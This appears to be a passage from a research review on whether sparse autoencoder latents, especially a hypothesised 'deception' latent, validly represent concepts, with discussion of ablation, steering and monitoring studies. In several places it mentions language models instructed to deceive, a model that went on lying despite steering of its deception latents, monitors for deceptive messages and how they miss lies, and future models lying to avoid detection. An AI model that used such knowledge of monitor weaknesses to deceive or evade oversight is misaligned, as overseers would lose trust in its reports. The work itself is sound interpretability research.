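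In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the latents that best match a probe are the ones that drive the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to respond deceptively with True or False. Their probe was a published "truth direction" $w$, which separates true from false statements in these activations with an AUC of 0.98. The SAE had 16,384 latents.

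They ranked the latents in two ways. The first score, $|w \cdot d_i|$, measures how well a latent's direction lines up with the probe. The other is a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the latent's value would affect the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|, \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}.$$

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The rankings shared 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, an overlap of about 12%, which is far more than chance would give but still small.

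Tiwari and colleagues then ablated latents that ranked high on both lists. Ablating 16 of these flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. When the team chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%.

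Part of this gap is expected. The gradient ranking selects latents by their estimated effect on the answer, and the probe-only set leaves out the latents at the top of that ranking. But the gradient was a poor guide by itself, as a comparison of sets of 16 shows:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
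| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Both rankings ignore how active a latent is. Ablation changes $M$ by roughly $-z_i\,\partial M/\partial z_i$, so a latent with a gradient of 2 and a value of 0.01 shifts $M$ by only 0.02, while one with a gradient of 0.1 and a value of 10 shifts it by 1. For the set in the top row, Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity by training a mask to find the latents whose actual contributions, $z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, add up to the probe's score. These latents moved the probe most and also flipped the most answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). The probe therefore did lead to latents that the model uses, once the selection considered activity as well as geometry. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same distinction, although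 their title suggests a broader failure of probes.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents aligned with a probe's direction steer about equally well. Steering adds a direction at full strength, whereas ablation removes only what was already there, so a well-aligned latent that is seldom active could steer well but have little effect when ablated.

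On 800 statements, ablating 16 of the shared latents changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True 710 times, so the ablation changed 12% of its True answers and 4% of its False ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These figures imply that 74 of the 90 changed answers had been correct, so the ablation mostly made the model follow the instruction to deceive and did not restore honesty.

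Ablating more latents didn't always have a larger effect. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. A group of latents can therefore seem unimportant when its members' effects cancel out.

The method ran into problems with other probes before the ablation stage. A logistic-regression probe for truth was at least 98% accurate at every setting tried, but its 30 most important latents changed almost completely when the penalty on large weights changed. For a probe that detects cheating in code, 74% of the score came from the SAE's reconstruction error. Ablating latents flipped about a third of that probe's predictions on reconstructed activations and almost none on the real ones. The main result comes from one model, one layer and one SAE.

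### What activates a latent and what it does

Automated interpretation names a latent after the texts that activate it, so the name may tell us little about the latent's effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each latent's input and output separately. They multiply the latent's direction by the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that the direction directly promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the listed tokens among the model's predictions after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

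Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones.

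The model may still use a latent that has a low output score. The score measures only a latent's push towards particular words, but a latent in an early or middle layer may affect the output through many later steps. In the party-game study, turning deception-labelled latents up and down did not stop the lying. Those latents may have responded to deception in the input without controlling whether the model deceived anyone.

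Choosing latents by their effects improves steering. On a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another by dropping latents with low output scores. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested on a larger scale whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five types, six sparsity levels and three language models, and compared each SAE's average automated interpretation score with its average steering score. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54,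 and absent or slightly negative for the densest.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. Steering scores roughly doubled, but their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. Their comparison doesn't quite test this, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, not the selected latents. It does show that an SAE's interpretability score poorly predicts how well researchers can steer with it.

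### When the effect depends on the context

A latent can also matter in every context but have different effects across them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues separated what a latent detects from whether it matters causally and how its effects vary. They ablated the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's logits.

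In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words, so that a list containing "produce" and "smell" had the answer "find". The model relied on a group of nine latents that were active on nearly all examples. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

Across four tasks that depend on information in the prompt, Hoang and colleagues found that only 3 of 239 selected latents pushed the logits in one consistent direction. This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, which has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Consistent directions were also rare among latents linked to the country a city is in, at 25 of the 10,632 with enough data, though these latents more often had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The experiments used one layer of one small model,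 and many latents fitted none of the patterns tested.

A latent that stands for deception should probably have different effects in different contexts. It might make the model more likely to predict a contradiction in a courtroom transcript and a called bluff in a poker game. If it raised the probability of "betrayal" everywhere, it would look more like a latent for vocabulary. But varied effects support the label "deception" only if they fit deception in each context, because an unrelated latent's effects could also vary.

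### Editing one attribute at a time

Researchers can more easily say what an intervention should do when they already understand the task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task for which earlier researchers had closely studied GPT-2 Small's mechanism. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The three attributes that matter are the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear.

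From labelled sentences, they built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for Mary as the recipient is the average activation for sentences in which she is the recipient, minus the average for all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

To change the recipient to Anna, the researchers subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Anna}}$. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when they patch in activations from a real sentence about Anna. This sets a standard for SAE edits, which may remove one latent and add another. The researchers also measure how much of the activation each edit replaces, because an SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order could pass the accuracy test by overwriting everything at once.

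Standard SAEs trained on such sentences preserved enough information in their reconstructions for the model to do the task, but they did not separate the attributes and were much worse than the supervised dictionary at changing only one. Two newer types, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than a trained one, so this test distinguishes learned directions from random ones more clearly than the RAVEL scores did.

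The newer SAEs did best when an algorithm could pick whichever latents brought the activation closest to the target. They did worse when it had to pick the latents whose activity best matched "Mary" and "Anna". An SAE may therefore contain latents that control an attribute but are not the ones someone would name after it.

These results cover one small model and sentences built from templates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to identify the relevant attributes in advance. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model handles deception, so there is no equally good standard for judging a deception latent.

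### The right effect with the wrong name

Even a large and repeatable effect may not reveal what a latent represents. For example, the effect of the latents that Tiwari and colleagues ablated fits at least two interpretations. The latents might represent that a statement is true, or a leaning towards the answer "True".

If the model had been recognising true statements and reversing its answers to deceive, removing latents that represent truth should have pushed its answers towards "True", but they moved towards "False". This could mean that the latents do represent truth and the model often failed to follow the instruction to deceive, as its 40% accuracy suggests. It could also mean that the latents simply favour the word "True". Most flips occurred on true statements, but this doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the instruction may already have weakened the model's preference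 for "True" on those statements, making them the first to flip under any push towards "False".

Asking the model "Is this statement false?" and having it answer Yes or No could test whether the latents represent truth or the word "True". Ablating latents for truth should still change the answers, now towards Yes, while ablating latents for the word should have no such effect. The original experiment shows that the model used the latents, but this further test is needed to decide what they represent.

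### Pushing a model outside its normal range

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often produce activations unlike those the model computes on real inputs. Some of these differences are harmless, but others may trigger processes in later layers that ordinary text never triggers.

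In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could tell the difference. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes the later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them. In one task, the intervention had to make the model continue a sentence about a king with "she" instead of "he".

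Checking whether the edited activation looked normal did not help identify edits that worked through the wrong pathway. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. A better test restricted later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test identified the wrong pathway with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

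Experiments with planted pathways prove that such errors can happen, but they don't show that the errors are common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one set-up for subject–verb agreement, where an algorithm searched for a direction that worked but could not use the directions that normally carry most of the information. Liu and Chen also found that optimising interventions for success was a very effective way to find the planted pathways. SAE latents have some protection from this problem because SAE training doesn't reward successful interventions, but a researcher loses part of that protection by trying thousands of latents and keeping the one that steers best.

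Smaller and more specific interventions can rule out many of these alternatives. Suppose a deception latent takes values from 0 to 8 on ordinary text. Forcing it to 40, five times its maximum, could make the model talk about lies for many reasons. A better experiment would use the story about the alibi and set the latent to 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the latent stands for deception, the model should become steadily more confident that a witness will contradict the speaker, and lowering the value should reverse the change. Damage from an extreme value would be more likely to appear suddenly and garble unrelated parts of the output.

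The same changes should leave the story's genre, tone and grammar unchanged. A latent for sinister vocabulary would probably fail this test, since it should alter the choice of words more than the witness's answer. Ablating the latent on texts where it is naturally active would then show whether the model relies on it.

Some alternatives would remain possible even after all of this. Each latent could have a normal value even though no text produces that combination of values, the case Liu and Chen's test handled worst. The latent might also represent concealment, and the model might predict contradictions from anyone who hides something, whether or not they lie. If no intervention could distinguish concealment from lying, Harding would accept that there may be no fact about which the latent represents.

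## How much validity each use of features needs

If validity is a property of how scores are used, as Messick and Kane held, then the tests a latent has to pass depend on what someone wants to conclude from it. For example, a researcher studying why some headlines get more clicks can learn something from a latent without knowing whether it represents concealment or lying, or whether the language model uses it.

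### Discovering patterns nobody had specified

Peng and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why SAEs do well in some studies and badly in others. In the studies with poor results, researchers had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues cite the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and a test on 500 concepts in which four other methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. In the studies with good results, the concept was the answer to a question such as "What predicts clicks on a headline?" An SAE helps with such questions because it supplies a long list of candidates, whereas researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

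Rajiv Movva and colleagues built a method for generating hypotheses on this basis in 2025. With a separate check at the end, it works as follows:

1. A language model turns each headline into a list of numbers, and an SAE turns that list into a sparse code.
2. A statistical method picks a small number of latents, say 20, whose values best predict clicks. One option is LASSO, a regression that sets most of its weights to zero.
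3. A language model compares headlines that strongly activate a latent with headlines that don't activate it, and describes the difference, for example as "protests or actions of dissent". The hypothesis is then that headlines about protest get more clicks.
4. People or a language model label headlines for protest directly, without using the latent, and the researcher tests whether those labels predict clicks.

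A latent that detects a concept poorly can still lead to a true hypothesis. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines are about protest and average 30 clicks, while the rest average 20. The latent is active on only 400 of the protest headlines and on 100 of the rest. Headlines that activate it average 28 clicks and those that don't average 20.6, which may be enough of a difference for step 2 to select the latent. Step 4 then measures the full difference of 10 clicks between protest headlines and the rest, because it no longer depends on the latent. If the same latent were used to detect protest headlines, it would miss 60% of them.

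If the description is wrong, the labels will probably fail to predict clicks and the researcher will drop the hypothesis. The SAE therefore only has to preserve enough information about a concept for step 2 to detect it. If the SAE has lost the concept, the researcher misses a discovery but doesn't draw a false conclusion.

The check has to use new headlines, since about 3,300 of 65,536 unrelated latents would pass a 5% significance test by chance. It should also use statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends for large-scale hypothesis generation. A hypothesis that passes may still reflect something else that goes with protest, such as the publisher. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) controls for such variables when selecting latents.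 The labels must also be valid. An annotator who mistakes sinister vocabulary for deception could confirm a false hypothesis about deception, so the check moves the measurement problem from the latent to the annotator.

According to Peng and colleagues, Movva and colleagues' method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give more detailed results for a toolkit that compares collections of text. They ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, regardless of who or what had written it. For each latent, they compared the share of texts that activated it in each collection.

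They first tried this on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 rated the top five latents against the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for something unrelated. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for replies written in different tones. For action films, the top latent was about action plots and dramatic confrontations. For musicals, the top latent was about developing a creative scenario, which scored 0.

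Jiang and colleagues then compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. They wrote new descriptions for the top 200 latents, had a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses, and had another model judge whether each reply fit each hypothesis. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often than the other models. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often. The Grok-4 comparison and two similar ones used 3.5 million tokens, while having a language model search for differences without an SAE used at least 25 million. The differences found with the SAE were also larger on average. The reported frequencies come from the judge rather than the latents, so their accuracy depends on the judge.

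### Flagging inputs

A monitor that flags deceptive messages relies on the latent's value for every message, with no later step to catch its errors. Its users need to know how accurate it is on new messages under the conditions of use, including other languages, subjects and writers. For example, the latent described as "mentions of living rooms" would pass a test in English but fail one in French.

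The test also has to reflect how rare deception is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On a test set that is half deceptive, about 99% of the monitor's flags are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 real messages are deceptive, the monitor catches 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

The latent's name can be wrong as long as the flags are right. The classifier can also combine many latents, none of which has to measure deception. Suppose retraining the SAE mixes the latents, so that $z' = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. For any classifier weights $w$,

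$$w \cdot z = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot z'.$$

A linear classifier can therefore undo the mixing and give exactly the same answers, so Joshi and colleagues consider this much uncertainty about the latents harmless for yes-or-no classification. Even so, an SAE may not be worth using for flagging, because ordinary probes usually detect a known concept at least as well. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need the latents for one concept to be separate from those for others, and that editing knowledge needs every latent to be separate.

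An SAE might be worth using if a flag has to come with a reason. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to find linguistic cues of AI-written text and builds classifiers from them. If a teacher shows a student the cue that led to a flag, both the flag and the description of the cue have to be right.

### Explaining one output

Peng and colleagues also count explanations of a model's behaviour as discovery. Their example is a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in which a model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were already active, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this with interventions.

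Peng and colleagues say that such hypotheses are easy to check because we can see whether a proposed addition latent is active during addition. This check isn't enough for an explanation, because an active latent may have no effect on the answer. To say that a model refused a request because it detected deception, we need evidence that a latent tracks deception in similar texts and that it affected this refusal. The latent doesn't need to track every other kind of deception.

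An average effect doesn't establish what happened in one case. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 latents, 12% of the model's answers flipped, so most answers didn't depend on those latents strongly enough to change. To explain a particular answer, a researcher has to intervene on the prompt that produced it. Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what would have happened on a specific input are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, since a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one latent removed. But the result depends on what replaces the latent's value and which other activations stay fixed.

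Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give two reasons for caution about such experiments. When researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the heads were unimportant. A large effect can also mislead. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing because it disturbs other regions that produce the song, yet the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region.

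### Saying that a model has or lacks a concept

Claiming that a model has a concept of deception requires the kinds of evidence needed for both flagging and explanation, across many contexts. One or more latents should track deception in new kinds of text, including plainly worded lies. The model should use these latents, and changing them should have effects that fit deception better than secrecy, sinister vocabulary or a preference for the word "False".

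Someone who claims that a model lacks the concept also needs to show that their search would have found it. Let $p$ be our initial probability that the model has the concept, and $q$ the probability that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never finds a concept that is absent, then after an unsuccessful search

$$P(\text{has it} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}.$$

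Suppose $p$ is 0.8. If the search has a 30% chance of finding the concept when it is present, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that it is present to 74%. If the search has a 95% chance, the probability falls to 17%.

A low $q$ can have many causes. The SAE may have lost the concept, split it among many latents, or learned it only in some training runs. Barez and colleagues note that low probe accuracy is similarly ambiguous. Labels can also be missing. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 latents, possibly because the company that published the SAE had removed many harmful features. Finding no match for "deception" in those descriptions would therefore be weak evidence about the model.

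Researchers can estimate $q$ by running the same search on concepts they know a model has. If it finds all 60 of 60 such concepts, they can be 95% confident that its success rate on similar concepts is at least about 95%. Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind with planted features, and several types of SAE missed more than 90% of them. To test a search for deception, the known concepts would need to be as rare in the training text and as hard to detect as deception.

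The same problem arises when someone uses an inactive deception latent as evidence that a model is being honest. As the party game showed, such a latent can stay inactive while a model lies, so its inactivity is reassuring only if it activated reliably in earlier tests on the kind of lie in question.

### Proposed standards of inference

Several groups have proposed general standards for when evidence supports a claim about a model's internals. Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 website whose main pages name no author, applies five types of validity to claims that a component of a model performs some computation. Construct validity concerns whether the concept is well defined and whether other methods also find it. Internal and external validity concern whether the component causes the behaviour and whether its effects are specific and hold more widely. Measurement validity covers reliability and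 calibration, and interpretive validity concerns whether the name given to the component goes beyond the evidence.

The site combines these into five grades, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines:

- *Proposed*: the claim is testable and has some measurements behind it.
- *Causally suggestive*: removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one does.
- *Mechanistically supported*: the component is also sufficient for the behaviour, and its effect is specific.
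- *Triangulated*: methods with different assumptions agree.
- *Validated (within scope)*: the account is complete for a stated range of inputs.

A claim that the evidence contradicts counts as disconfirmed, which lies outside this scale.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates SAE features as weak on all five types of validity. It places most features at "proposed" and the best, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, close to "causally suggestive". It marks several criteria "not tested" or "not done", but other researchers have run relevant tests, some before May 2026, the date on the site's taxonomy.

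| Criterion | Site's assessment | What other researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The feature stays off for related concepts | Not tested | Klotz and colleagues edited one attribute in pictures, and groups matched to unedited attributes switched in 12% to 21% of cases |
| An intervention changes only the intended behaviour | Not tested | Makelov and colleagues found that newer SAEs came close to a supervised dictionary on one well-understood task |
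| Features stay the same with different training data | Not tested | Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% to 29% of latents in one type of SAE matched those from a longer training run |
| Researchers have ruled out other names | Not done | Ma and colleagues tested 248 "reasoning" latents and accepted none |
| Another method finds the same features | No comparisons exist | Chanin and colleagues found no SAE whose first-letter latents matched a linear probe |

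These tests cover only some features and models, so they don't settle whether SAE features in general meet the criteria. Most of the results support the site's low grades, and for some labels the results are worse than "not tested" suggests. The site's claim that the evidence from activating passages is circular is a little unfair, since researchers usually score a description on new passages, though often similar ones.

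Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the kind of question it can answer. Observations can show that a latent predicts refusal, and interventions can show that changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. Neither shows that the latent is *the* refusal mechanism. Researchers should state exactly what quantity they want to know and which other explanations would produce the same data. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use only to mean that information is present.

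In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. They want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud goes further and asks researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, which would make it harder to rename a latent after each failure.

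Hu and colleagues propose principles for researchers to revisit as results come in, rather than a checklist. They ask researchers to treat even the choice of object, such as a neuron, a latent or a whole subspace, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then ask whether the model uses the information, what role it plays and how the parts work together, keeping in mind that each answer depends on how it was measured. When a model's mechanism suggests something about the outside world, Hu and colleagues require independent evidence about the world, much as step 4 of hypothesis generation does.

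All these proposals treat decoding and use as separate claims, and none treats an intervention's effect as proof of what a component represents. They differ over what to conclude from a latent that appears in only one training run. Mechanistic Validity holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest type of validity, so unreliable measurement keeps the claim at "proposed" regardless of the other evidence. Hu and colleagues would ask whether the single latent is the wrong thing to examine, since the subspace around it may recur in every run. For Joshi and colleagues, the conclusion depends on the task, because a classifier can tolerate mixing that would ruin an edit.

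The weakest-link rule makes sense for a general claim that a model contains a "deception feature", but it is too strict for some other uses. An unstable latent can suggest a true hypothesis about headlines. It can also help explain one output if interventions show that the model used the latent's direction. This is consistent with the Mechanistic Validity site, whose grades apply to claims about what a component computes.

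Some researchers would rather judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks than by whether they recover a model's true structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations of the model's internals that would hold on that task but fail elsewhere. This requirement matters less for flagging, where researchers can test the monitor directly in many conditions, than when nobody can produce the condition they are worried about, such as a future model that lies to avoid detection.

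### The cost of testing thousands of features

If a complete set of tests took one working day per latent, testing an SAE with 65,536 latents would take one person about 260 years. Barez and colleagues, who propose their own evaluation in five dimensions, acknowledge that the computation required could be prohibitive in large studies. Some claims also need far more testing than others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that the number of trials needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the claim's threshold. For example, confirming that ablating a group of latents flips more than 10% of answers takes about 25 times as many trials when the true figure is 12% as when it is 20%.

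Automation can reduce the work of reviewing explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model checks a reported explanation against a list of requirements. In a demonstration on a toy circuit, the tool flagged that the analysis had not been repeated from different random starting points. Researchers still have to run such missing experiments themselves.

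Most uses don't require testing the whole dictionary. Researchers studying headlines have to check only their 20 hypotheses, and those explaining one refusal have to test only the latents they mention. Researchers could also test a random sample of 200 latents to estimate the share of the dictionary with accurate names to within about 7 percentage points, but the estimate wouldn't show whether a particular name, such as "deception", was accurate. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* likewise treats partial verdicts as normal and doesn't expect most findings to reach the highest grade.

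When researchers claim that a concept is absent, it is harder to limit validation to a few latents, because nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Researchers can instead test the search procedure on known concepts, which might take 60 controls rather than 65,536 separate studies. Even a few good controls may be hard to make for deception, because representations of lies may be easier to find in a model trained to lie than in one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.
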